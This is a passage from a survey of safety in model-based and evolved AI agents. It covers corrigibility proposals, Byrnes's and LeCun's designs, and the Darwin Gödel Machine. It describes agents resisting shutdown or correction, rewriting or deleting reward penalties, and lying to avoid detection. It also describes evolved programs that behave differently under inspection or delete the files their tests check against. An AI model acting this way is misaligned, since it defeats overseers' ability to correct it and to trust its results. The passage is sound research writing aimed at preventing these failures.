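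Dreamer 4 has a simpler control mechanism, a task prompt that people can change while it runs. A fixed series of prompts leads it through the steps towards getting a diamond. The rewards, values and actions it predicts depend on the current prompt. If training scores each imagined sequence on a single task, it gives the policy no reason to prevent people from changing the task.

Dreamer 4's horizon is also short. Its discount factor is 0.997 and it acts 20 times a second, so a reward 12 seconds away counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away for less than 3%. It therefore has little to gain from resisting being switched off. However, the people who write its prompts supply the long-term plan, and developers who wanted the agent to plan for itself would have to lengthen the horizon.

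### Judging the future by the current reward function

Suppose a robot can either finish its task or rewrite its own reward function. The current function gives the finished task a score of 10. If the robot rewrites the function, the task stays undone. The current function scores that outcome at 0, but the new one would record 100. A planner that predicts the reward that will be recorded compares 10 with 100 and rewrites the function, while a planner that scores every imagined future with the current function compares 10 with 0 and finishes the task.

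Everitt and colleagues call the design that finishes the task current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, which are agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. If S_t is the state of the world at a later step t, and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step, an ordinary planner maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t).

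A current-RF planner that chooses its action at step k maximises

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

It imagines the same futures but scores them all with the function it has at step k.

This planner has no reason to corrupt its goal, but it may resist correction, like the realistic agents in the self-modification theorems. Suppose engineers are about to correct the robot's reward function. By the current function, the robot would score 10 if it kept its old goal and 2 if it pursued the corrected one, and it would lose 1 point by avoiding the engineers. A planner that foresees how the correction will change its behaviour avoids them, because it expects 9 points if it does and 2 if it doesn't.

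Everitt and colleagues propose making the planner ignore that effect. It plans as if it will keep pursuing its current goal even if the reward function changes. It calculates a value of 10 for carrying on and 9 for avoiding the engineers, so it carries on and they can correct it. After the correction, it plans with the new function.

An example illustrates the difference. On a small grid, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes a user on the grid, the user corrects the function. The agent can also stand on special tiles that change the reward for each object.

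- An agent that maximises recorded reward changes the settings so that both objects earn a point, then collects both.
- A current-RF planner that foresees changes to its goal avoids the user and the special tiles, and collects rocks.
- A current-RF planner that ignores such changes leaves the tiles alone, passes the user without trying to avoid the meeting, and collects diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues derive these outcomes from causal diagrams and report no experiments with trained agents. Their result for the planner that ignores changes depends on two assumptions. First, the reward function must not affect the world directly. If other people could read the function, the robot might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Second, the rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on which reward function the agent has. A planner that ignores changes also won't protect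 its reward function from accidents, so the choice between the designs depends on whether accidents or an agent blocking corrections is the greater danger.

Another approach is to treat the user's feedback as evidence about the goal they intended. On the grid, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. But it might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user, and it would ignore a correction that it wrongly judged uninformative.

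As published, MuZero is closer to the planner that predicts future readings, because it learns to predict the rewards it observes. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it could learn to tamper with its reward after first doing so by chance. Dreamer 4 is closer to a current-RF planner, because its reward predictor stays fixed while its policy trains. It also trains on recordings, so its actions in training cannot affect the real reward process. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that learn while deployed, but they expect many of their results to apply in some form to agents that learn from recorded data.

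Neither version of current-RF planning stops an agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function, for instance by taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's belief about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has taped over its camera may still need to know where the real diamonds are to predict what it would see without the tape. But this approach requires the reward function to interpret the agent's internal state correctly.

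That would be difficult with MuZero, whose hidden state only has to support predictions of rewards, values and moves. Dreamer is usually trained to reconstruct observations from its states, so those states may preserve more of the information a reward function would need. Some variants, such as *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), don't use reconstruction.

### Rewarding an agent for accepting correction

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the goal instead of the planner's assumptions. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or refuse corrections sent through an approved channel. Refusing is free, so the agent has no reason to pay for any other way of blocking them. The transformation then removes the advantage of refusing by setting the reward for each choice to

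R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + δ·[i = 1].

The subscript i is 1 if the agent accepts corrections and 0 if it refuses them. Q(s, a_0) is the total reward expected under the original goal from action a in situation s if the agent refuses corrections. The agent receives this amount even when it accepts, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. It gets the reward when it chooses the action, before the action has any effect, and its discount factor is 0, so it gains nothing in later steps from protecting its goal.

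In a made-up grid, a goal square ten steps away is worth 32 points, the discount factor for the original goal is 0.95, and a tile on the way has a 90% chance of requesting shutdown. Pressing a button that disables the tile adds four steps. Going straight to the goal is worth about 19.2 points if the agent refuses shutdown and 1.9 if it accepts, while pressing the button first is worth about 15.6. An agent that merely cannot refuse will therefore press the button. Under the transformation with δ = 8, going straight and accepting is worth 27.2, compared with 23.6 for pressing the button and accepting and 19.2 for going straight and refusing, so the agent goes straight and accepts shutdown.

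Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives an agent no incentive to avoid corrections and that, until a correction is requested, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent pursuing it directly. The original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The comparison also assumes that an action has the same consequences whichever goal produced it, which may be false if people cooperate more readily with an agent they can correct. Blocking a correction must have at least a small downside for the agent, because otherwise it could be indifferent between blocking the correction and allowing it.

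An agent that accepts corrections could still build another that doesn't. Hudson extends the transformation to penalise actions that create such agents, but this requires a list of those actions. Golden Handcuffs has a similar difficulty recognising dangerous successors.

Hudson tested the basic transformation in a gridworld, a simple environment made of squares, adapted from DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent had to cross two tiles, each of which had a 90% chance of shutting it down. Only one of the tiles was an approved shutdown channel, and the agent could disable either with a button. Hudson trained the same small network in five ways, 64 times each.

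The transformed agent accepted approved shutdown in 89% of runs with both tiles active and in 92% with only the approved tile active. These rates are about as high as possible, because the request came only 90% of the time. None of the other four set-ups reached 10%. An agent that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button for the approved tile in 62% of runs with both tiles active and in 80% with only the approved tile active. When the approved channel was inactive, the transformed agent always reached its goal.

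In a second gridworld, the agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a request to replace its policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. The transformed agent accepted the change about 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, while a standard agent accepted it about 5% of the time. Giving the agent a large reward for accepting worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

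These are good results for a safety method in a small environment, but both tests used a model-free actor-critic agent. A planner could use its world model to calculate the value of each action under refusal, but errors in the model would then also affect the corrigible goal. Hudson also had to define the approved channel in advance. The tests do not show whether a planner that discovered new ways to block corrections would correctly estimate the loss in value from using them.

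*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) argues that no single reward can secure every aspect of corrigibility. The proof considers agents that can switch themselves off or permanently replace all later rewards with a number more than twice the normal maximum. It also includes catastrophic states that people consider bad but the reward function scores as positive. The result applies to agents that maximise a discounted sum of recorded rewards, with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, so it does not directly rule out Hudson's goal, which has a discount factor of 0.

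Nayebi proposes scoring an agent separately on five things: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. The weights differ enough that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. In the one-step version, the agent earns the top score only by waiting for a person's approval, so it always waits. An office robot built this way would ask before every action, and its owner would soon want to relax the rule. For longer tasks, Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays bounded if the learned scores and the planner are accurate enough.

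### What experiments have found

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduced eight small environments that test how agents handle problems such as interruption, side effects and reward gaming. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance score measures what the designers want. In one environment, a robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. Leike and colleagues tested two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the environments satisfactorily. Both agents are model-free, so the results are little evidence about agents that plan. In several of the environments, a better planner would also be better at collecting reward for behavior the designers did not want.

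The best-known test of goal misgeneralisation used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, even though the reward function had been correct throughout. Putting the coin in random places in as few as 2% of the training levels considerably reduced the problem.

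These agents were model-free too, but a planner would face the same ambiguity. In the original levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same rewards, so a reward predictor could learn either. If it learned the second, the agent would plan an efficient route to the right-hand end even when the coin was elsewhere. But engineers could test a separate reward predictor on pictures of misplaced coins before the agent acted.

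An error in the world model can mislead a planner even if the reward function is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore judges model error by its effect on planning rather than by how well the model fits the data. Because a planner searches for the highest predicted score, it tends to select plans that its model overrates. Suppose every plan is really worth 5, and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring plan will have a predicted score of about 6.5 if the agent searches 10 plans and about 8.2 if it searches 1,000, but its real value will be 5 in both cases.

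Ha and Schmidhuber observed this effect in *World Models* (2018), a forerunner of Dreamer. They trained a controller inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs to survive. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. With very little randomness in the model, the controller survived an average of 2,086 steps there but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. Making the model more random lowered the average in the model to 918 steps and raised the average in the real game to 1,092. The controller had been tuned by an evolutionary method and did no search when it acted, so an agent can exploit a model without searching at that point.

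Later designs limit the problem. Half of Dreamer 4's training sequences are selected to show a player completing a task. Hafner and colleagues train the world model only on the other half, so that it does not become too optimistic. They also penalise the policy for departing from what it learned by imitating human players. In MuZero, the policy network steers the search towards familiar actions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) found that MuZero's model generalises poorly to unseen policies, and that this steering helps by keeping the search where the model is more accurate.

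The same caution could slow a correction. If engineers change the goal so that the best plan is now unfamiliar, the policy network will steer the search away from that plan, and the model's predictions about it will be unreliable if the search does reach it. The agent would need new experience before it could pursue the corrected goal well.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, shows that failures can remain when the reward and the model are both exact. It searches using the real rules of Go instead of a learned world model. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The main attack gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the group. KataGo rates the group as safe until the group can no longer be saved. A strong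 amateur later learned the attack and used it to win without a computer's help.

KataGo had the correct definition of winning, so the fault lay in what its networks had learned about which positions lead to a win. More search made the attack succeed less often but did not eliminate it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences against newly trained opponents. The opponents won 91% of games against a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, 81% against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against one with a different network architecture.

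An office robot may never face an opponent that spends millions of games looking for its weaknesses, so we can't use these rates to estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use. The rates do show that an agent can perform excellently on average while its value function contains serious errors, and that patching the known examples may leave similar errors in place.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

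Much of the argument about tampering assumes that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. Alex Turner disputed this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In the methods he considers, which adjust a policy directly, reward determines how strongly the training algorithm reinforces the computations that led to recent actions. Rewarding a robot for clean floors might produce one that looks for dirt, follows a cleaning routine or tries to make floors shine. The robot would come to care about the sensor reading only if thinking about the reading had led to actions that earned reward.

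The CoinRun agents learned to pursue something other than the source of their reward, which supports the narrower part of this claim. This doesn't show that a more capable agent would never aim at reward, and Michael Cohen's argument about agents that must keep learning new tasks is a reason to think some would.

Turner's argument about model-free training does not carry over directly to MuZero, which chooses each action using a search that adds up predicted rewards and values. But the networks that make these predictions have learned only from the rewards in MuZero's past games. If MuZero has never encountered tampering, they may give a tampering plan no special value, though, as with MC-AIXI-CTW, this protection would weaken as the model improved.

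Dreamer is an intermediate case because its policy learns from predicted rewards but does not calculate them when it acts. Turner's account therefore fits the finished policy fairly well, and most of the reinforcement comes from imagined experience. The policy might still have learned to exploit a mistake in the reward predictor, and correcting the predictor afterwards would not by itself remove that behavior.

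An experiment could help separate these possibilities by giving a model-free agent, MuZero and Dreamer the same opportunity to tamper or resist correction. No published experiment appears to have done this, or to have compared these three agents with an AIXI approximation and an evolved controller on one safety test. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compared two model-free agents, and Hudson compared five ways of training one network. Hudson's shutdown grid is small enough that comparing all these designs on it looks feasible.

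## Two proposals for AGI built on model-based reinforcement learning

MuZero got its rewards from games, and Dreamer 4 got its rewards from recordings of play. An agent that ran a company or did research would need a reward function for the real world. Steven Byrnes and Yann LeCun have each described a more capable agent with the same main parts, but they disagree about how hard it would be to make one safe. Byrnes, who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, studies the design because he expects someone to build it, and he hopes no one does before there is a plan for making it safe. LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, advocates his design and argues that people could control it.

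### Byrnes's brain-like agent

Byrnes thinks people can invent science and run companies because the human brain has a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that engineers will eventually copy or reinvent it. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the result as a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. The agent would use an actor-critic design, as Dreamer does.

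In Byrnes's 2021 threat model, the agent has three learned parts: a world model, a planner and a value function. All three keep learning after deployment. The fourth part, the reward function, is code that people write. Its scores adjust the value function, which rates the planner's next ideas. Byrnes thinks that in the brain, the cortex and several other regions do the learning, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply most of the reward function, such as the rule that pain is bad. He says a few neuroscientists agree with this division, a few disagree and most have never considered it.

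The reward function might take input from a button or a camera, while the value function rates ideas in the world model. For example, someone who has never heard of football can't want to play it, even if they would enjoy it. People also have feelings about whether the universe is infinite, though no innate drive could detect whether it is. Similarly, an agent could form a view about editing its own reward function before it had ever done so.

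The worry is that the value function will mispredict the sum of future rewards. Byrnes first wrote that the value function would differ from the reward function, but accepted a commenter's correction that it should differ, because it estimates future reward. The commenter suggested that the value function must almost never be catastrophically wrong, as well as being accurate on average.

### How the failure story changed

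In the 2021 version, researchers put most of their effort into the learning parts, give the agent simple reward functions, such as points for correct answers to maths problems, and later try to fix the agent's behaviour by trial and error. The reward function may not match what people want, and the value function may not match the reward function. The second mismatch can appear late. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent that has been helpful for seven years reads a philosophy book, decides that everything has a mind, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. He expected a series of worsening accidents over some years, ending in one that people could not reverse.

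A commenter doubted that there would be such a series of accidents, because early systems would be too weak to cause alarming ones and later systems would know to wait. Byrnes has since moved closer to this view, and now expects capabilities to rise very fast and a single system to end up dominant. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that an agent of this type would by default treat people well only while doing so served its goals.

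Byrnes's explanation is that an agent trained only by reward can learn from watching people without adopting their values. Suppose it sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already wants ice cream, but it does not come to value queueing or the man. People, by contrast, pick up each other's customs partly because they have an innate drive to fit in. Byrnes thinks today's language models inherit some human decency by imitating human text, but an agent trained only by reward would not.

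He has also narrowed the cases in which a faulty value function matters. If an agent keeps learning as it works, the reward function soon corrects most of the value function's mistakes. One exception is an irreversible action, such as permanently editing the reward function or creating another AGI. The other is an experience the agent deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse an addictive drug so as not to want more of it. Outside these cases, the main problem is deciding what to write in the reward function.

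Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, notes that a sensible-sounding penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because the code can only respond to lies that somebody detects. Suppose the office robot breaks a mug. It loses 2 points if it admits this, 20 points if it lies and the staff find out, and nothing if it lies and they don't. Lying then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%, and the robot can lower that chance by hiding the pieces.

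By July 2026 Byrnes was arguing more bluntly that nobody knows how to write a function about the real world that would lead to good outcomes if an agent ruthlessly maximised it. Even a seemingly harmless reward, given when a supervisor presses an "approve" button, could lead the agent to kidnap the supervisor's children to get the button pressed.

Byrnes thinks that replacing the code with a trained model that judges behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. A resourceful person paid for years to get high scores from a language-model judge would probably become an expert at tricking it. Designers could penalise unfamiliar plans, but he expects them to weaken the penalty because they want the agent to have new ideas. Golden Handcuffs faces the same trade-off with its parameter L. Still, Byrnes calls this way of building AGI terrifying but not certain to be fatal, and he thinks a solution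 probably exists.

### A penalty that never fires

Byrnes explains how an agent might remove a safeguard without malice. Suppose the office robot earns 1 point for each room it cleans and loses 1,000 points if it injures someone. Its designers train it carefully, and nobody gets hurt. Like the robot that had never dirtied a corridor, it has no chance to learn about the penalty, so its value function reflects the reward for cleaning rooms but not the penalty for injuries.

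Suppose the robot becomes capable enough to understand its own code. Its world model predicts that an injury would trigger the penalty and that the resulting update would make it drive slowly from then on. The value function still gives no weight to the injury itself, but it does give weight to the rooms a slower robot would leave dirty.

A made-up example shows how this could favour deleting the penalty. The robot expects to clean 10,000 more rooms. It sees a 10% chance that it will injure someone at the halfway point, after which the penalty would halve its speed and it would clean 2,500 fewer rooms. That is an average loss of 250 rooms. If editing the code takes as long as cleaning five rooms, the robot gains by deleting the penalty, and nothing then corrects it when it hurts someone. It would gain from the deletion at any chance of injury above 0.2%.

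If the robot could not edit its code, the first injury would trigger the penalty and the robot would learn from it. If the penalty had fired in training, the value function would already rate injuries as very bad, and the robot would have a reason to keep the penalty. The theorem that realistic agents preserve their goals does not rule out the robot removing the penalty, because such an agent protects the goal it plans with, and this robot plans with a value function that does not include the penalty.

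Byrnes deduces this from how a critic learns, without experimental evidence, and designers can interrupt the process at several points. The value function may already have learned something relevant, since a robot that has lost points for bumping into desks may rate all collisions as bad. Designers could also trigger the penalty in training with crash-test dummies, though the robot might learn only to avoid dummies. They could block the robot's access to the code, but this becomes harder as the robot gets better at finding ways in.

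A more basic remedy is to score each imagined future with the reward function itself, as current-RF optimisation does. The penalty would then count in planning even if it had never been triggered. The commenter who corrected Byrnes on value functions recommended something similar. Byrnes replied that rewards may depend on things an agent can't calculate directly, such as whether a person will be pleased. The agent would have to predict those rewards from experience, and its predictions would miss whatever that experience hadn't covered.

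### Shaping desires or designing drives

Byrnes proposes two plans for making such an agent safe, but he says both have severe problems that may have no solution. The first is to set the agent's desires directly. For example, engineers could find the activity in the world model that represents "following the law" and make the value function rate it highly, so they would not need a reward function that could recognise lawful behaviour.

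Byrnes's main doubt is that the agent keeps learning, which can change the ideas its desires are attached to. Suppose engineers give the office robot a desire to help the staff. At first, "the staff" means the people in the office and "helping" means fetching things and cleaning up. After a year of learning, the robot may count other robots as staff, or conclude that people work better without their phones. Byrnes is also uneasy because no agent has ever had a motivation system like this, so there is no record of how one behaves.

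In the discussion of his 2021 threat model, Byrnes suggested that the agent could do nothing whenever it expected every available action to have a negative value. Its values would then only have to make every catastrophic action negative and give it no wish to change this arrangement. Golden Handcuffs uses a similar threshold to decide when to call a mentor. Byrnes's version would need a detector that recognised every catastrophe in advance, and he did not claim to know how to build one.

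The second plan is to design a reward function modelled on human social instincts. Some people are wise and kind, which suggests that a reward function can produce such agents. Byrnes estimates that the human genome specifies compassion and the tendency to follow norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. He hypothesises that the hypothalamus and brainstem, which can't understand language or office politics, detect moments when a person briefly imagines someone else's feelings and respond with reward or discomfort.

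Byrnes uses the term "non-behaviourist" for reward functions of this kind, which depend on what the agent is thinking as well as what it visibly does. They might help in the broken mug case, because the agent would find it unpleasant to imagine a colleague's distress at being deceived, even if the colleague never found out. But people sometimes avoid feeling sympathy by not thinking about the person they are hurting, and an agent might learn to do the same.

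Byrnes's biggest concern about this plan is that social instincts may work well only in agents that think at human speed and live in a human society where nobody has overwhelming power. Those conditions might have to last for as long as the agent runs, and he doubts this is feasible for AGI. Copying the instincts exactly would also give the AGI spite and a desire for status. He now sees the two plans as points on a spectrum, but this has not made him like either one more.

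### LeCun's fixed costs

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks how machines could plan, and how they could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. His agent minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. One part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, is a fixed function that measures the agent's immediate "discomfort". The other part, the trainable critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. These correspond to Byrnes's reward function and value function with the signs reversed, which is why Byrnes counts the design as model-based reinforcement learning.

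LeCun (2022) set out the planning procedure in slides for a talk. Starting from the current state s₀, the agent looks for a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, … that minimises

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).

Pred is the world model, and C is the cost, which combines the intrinsic cost with the critic's estimate. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions of the plan it finds. It can also use its plans to train a policy that acts without searching, much as an experienced driver no longer has to think about how to drive.

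LeCun's suggestions for what could raise the intrinsic cost include damage to the robot, low battery, boredom, holding dangerous tools and seeing people in pain. Seeing people happy would lower it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. LeCun has since called such safety terms guardrail objectives. The agent must find a plan that satisfies them as well as a task objective, which measures whether the plan would do the job.

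He thinks this design is safe for two main reasons. The intrinsic cost is fixed, so the agent cannot learn to get around it. The guardrails also apply to every plan before the agent acts, whereas training a language model only makes bad answers less likely. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate. He regards safety as an engineering problem, like making aircraft or cars safe, in which engineers would add safeguards and test them as the systems improved.

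The second reason partly answers Byrnes's argument about a penalty that has never fired. LeCun's agent can apply the intrinsic cost to states it has only imagined, so a penalty for injury counts in planning even if nobody has ever been hurt. This works only as far ahead as the agent plans, and beyond that the agent relies on the critic, which has the same gap as Byrnes's value function.

Suppose the office robot plans five steps ahead and considers pushing a tall cabinet aside to clean faster. If the cabinet would fall on someone at step four, the plan includes the injury and gets an enormous penalty. If it would fall at step seven, the plan scores well, because the critic was never trained on an injury. The robot replans as it goes, so after two steps it can predict the fall and stop, unless the cabinet is already tipping by then. A longer horizon would help, but predictions usually get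 worse the further ahead they reach.

Designers also have to decide how strict a guardrail should be. If an injury subtracts 1,000 points, a plan with a 0.1% chance of injury loses 1 point on average, and the robot will accept that risk to save 2 points of effort. A guardrail that allowed no chance of injury would keep the robot from moving. If the limit were one in a million per plan, a robot that ran 1,000 plans a day, each at the limit, would have about a 26% chance of injuring someone in 300 days. This assumes that its predictions are right, but planners tend to select plans whose risks they underestimate.

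### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that LeCun's architecture might lead to friendly AI. He objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost, and that LeCun's suggestions would make things worse.

Several of the proposed drives give the agent reasons to escape control. If a low battery is unpleasant and people might not recharge it, the agent gains by securing its own power supply. If boredom is unpleasant and people might give it dull work, it gains by choosing its own work. Byrnes argues that treating the agent well would not be enough, because someone with no concern for others can respond to kindness by pretending to return it. Removing these drives isn't simple either, since an agent may need curiosity to learn. Even a wish to design a better solar cell gives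 it a reason to stay in operation and gather resources.

A different problem is that the drives meant to make the agent kind could reward it for abusing people. LeCun describes these drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would be implemented. In his version, people watch recordings from the robot's camera and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a nearby person is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of the scores, freeze it permanently and install it in the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

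Keeping the network fixed prevents drift but also preserves its mistakes. The agent might discover that films of happy people lower its cost, then make its own films and find that certain odd textures lower the cost further. The critic could also misjudge plans unlike anything in its experience. In both cases, the planner would seek out the inputs that the networks misjudge. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller exploited its learned model in much the same way.

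A commenter noted that LeCun's intrinsic cost takes the world model's internal state as input, not raw video. Byrnes thought this might reduce the errors in unfamiliar situations, but it creates a problem for a fixed cost function. Because the world model keeps learning, the state that means "a person is in pain" may change over time while the function that evaluates it stays the same.

Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning as well, perhaps so much that its higher levels hardly changed in five years. The fixed cost would stay accurate for longer, and people would have time to understand the system, but the agent could learn much less on the job. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* is a longer response that proposes further changes to the architecture. Its case for studying the design doesn't depend on anyone building it, because researchers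 need practice at finding flaws in safety proposals.

LeCun's comparison with aircraft safety is a partial answer to Byrnes. Engineers can build an aircraft without a complete theory of safe flight, and AI researchers could likewise improve the intrinsic cost in stages. Byrnes thinks the order of work matters more for AGI than for aircraft. If researchers learn to build capable agents before they know how to make them care about people, he argues, they will have published instructions for building only dangerous ones. He would halt the rest of the research until someone solved this problem. His objection is strongest against the social drives, which require a network to recognise happiness or pain, and weaker against a narrow guardrail that sensors can check directly, such as a speed limit near people.

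### What exists so far

Researchers have built and tested parts of LeCun's design. In June 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. Meta's researchers then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions. This version used robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data.

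The system chose the movement whose predicted outcome looked most like a picture of the goal. Its cost function measured the difference between the two and included no guardrail, social drive or trainable critic, so the experiments tested LeCun's approach to planning but not to safety.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to continue this work. Byrnes groups the company with David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Richard Sutton's Oak Lab, which are also pursuing AGI through reinforcement learning or planning. No published experiment appears to have tested LeCun's guardrails in an agent that could do its task better by bypassing them. One useful test would be to keep a guardrail unchanged while the world model continues to learn, and measure how often the guardrail still recognises a violation. Another would be to give the planner increasing amounts of search time and check whether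 it finds violations that the guardrail misses.

### Would such agents be ruthless, and could people correct them?

Byrnes calls an agent ruthless if it does not intrinsically care whether people live or die. People are the obvious counterexample, since he believes that their voluntary actions come from reinforcement learning and planning. He replies that humans have an unusual reward function, and that people who lack normal social drives show what happens without it. This reply narrows his claim considerably, since ruthlessness would then come from the reward functions that researchers know how to write, and a better one could prevent it. Byrnes also acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain works by reinforcement learning at all.

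Alex Turner's argument that reward need not become an agent's goal is a more direct challenge. Byrnes answers that the argument mostly concerns agents that don't plan. He adds that an agent can fall well short of maximising its reward and still be ruthless. An agent that wanted a mixture of paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would care about people.

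The agent might turn out to be kind if it happened to act kindly in training and the reward reinforced its kindness. Suppose it receives a reward whenever its supervisor smiles. Byrnes expects it to end up wanting smiles, because they are easy to learn about, come just before the reward and predict it closely. This is plausible, but Byrnes is nearly certain of it, and the CoinRun agents are a reason for caution about any specific prediction. They do support his view that reward does not reliably produce the intended goal.

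Many developers would reply that they can correct bad behaviour when they see it, and that weaker systems will reveal the problems first. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning researchers can now turn off an agent that exploits a loophole, fix the reward function and try again. He expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the correction, because the agent would prepare for it as routinely as a person takes an umbrella when it might rain. Seeing a failure in a weaker system would not be enough either, because researchers have watched agents exploit their reward functions for decades without finding a general remedy.

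Correction is more likely to work for some failures than for others. If the office robot scrapes someone's shin and loses points, it may learn to be careful before it causes a serious injury. Byrnes's own account of continual learning supports this, since the reward function keeps correcting the agent as it acts. But punishing the robot for lies that people discover could teach it to hide its lies better. Hudson's corrigibility transformation is one attempt to remove the incentive to block corrections, though so far the evidence for it comes from experiments on small grids.

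Other AI systems could help people supervise the agent, but Byrnes doubts that occasional checks would work on long projects. If an agent had spent six months building a company, a weaker system that inspected one decision in a thousand would not know enough about the business to judge that decision. A supervisor that followed the project from the beginning would know more, but Byrnes expects its ideas and motives to shift as it learned what the agent had learned. Regularly resetting the agent and the supervisor would limit the drift, but it would also erase the experience that made the agent useful.

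## Evolved programs and self-rewriting coding agents

Byrnes and LeCun can each identify the component that would hold their agent's goal. Designers who use evolutionary search instead write a test to select programs, and they may not know how the program that passes it works.

Suppose engineers evolve a controller for the office robot. Each of 50 controllers cleans a test room, and its score is the dirt sensor's final reading. The search then makes five copies of each of the ten best controllers, with small random changes. One controller happens to drag a clean sheet of cardboard under the sensor and gets a perfect score. If its copies keep the trick, five controllers have it in the next generation, 25 in the second and all 50 in the third.

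AIXI tampers only if it has a hypothesis that predicts more reward from tampering, and MC-AIXI-CTW has to tamper by chance and learn from the result. In evolutionary search, tampering can spread without any controller predicting or learning anything, because copying spreads any change that raised the score. Random changes also tend to produce an easy trick before a difficult skill.

In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entrant, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to expand their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

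GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, produced a case of tampering. In one experiment, candidate programs scored well if their output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare the output with, so it gave every candidate a perfect score.

In the third case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation he tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed by luck. He solved the problem by tracking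 replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

These organisms were tiny programs with no concept of a test. Selection alone made them behave differently under inspection, by removing the ones that behaved the same way everywhere. An engineer who screens evolved controllers for dangerous behaviour could end up breeding controllers that are safe only during the screening.

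### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Newer systems use a language model to write the changes, which are far more likely to be useful than random ones. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine would rewrite its code only after proving that the new version was better. Such proofs are infeasible for practical AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a benchmark.

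The DGM evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and the code around it. This code contains the model's instructions and tools and sets the order of its steps. The agents rewrite only this code, and the model stays the same throughout a run. The first agent has just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

An archive holds the first agent and its usable descendants. In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children. The parent examines the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

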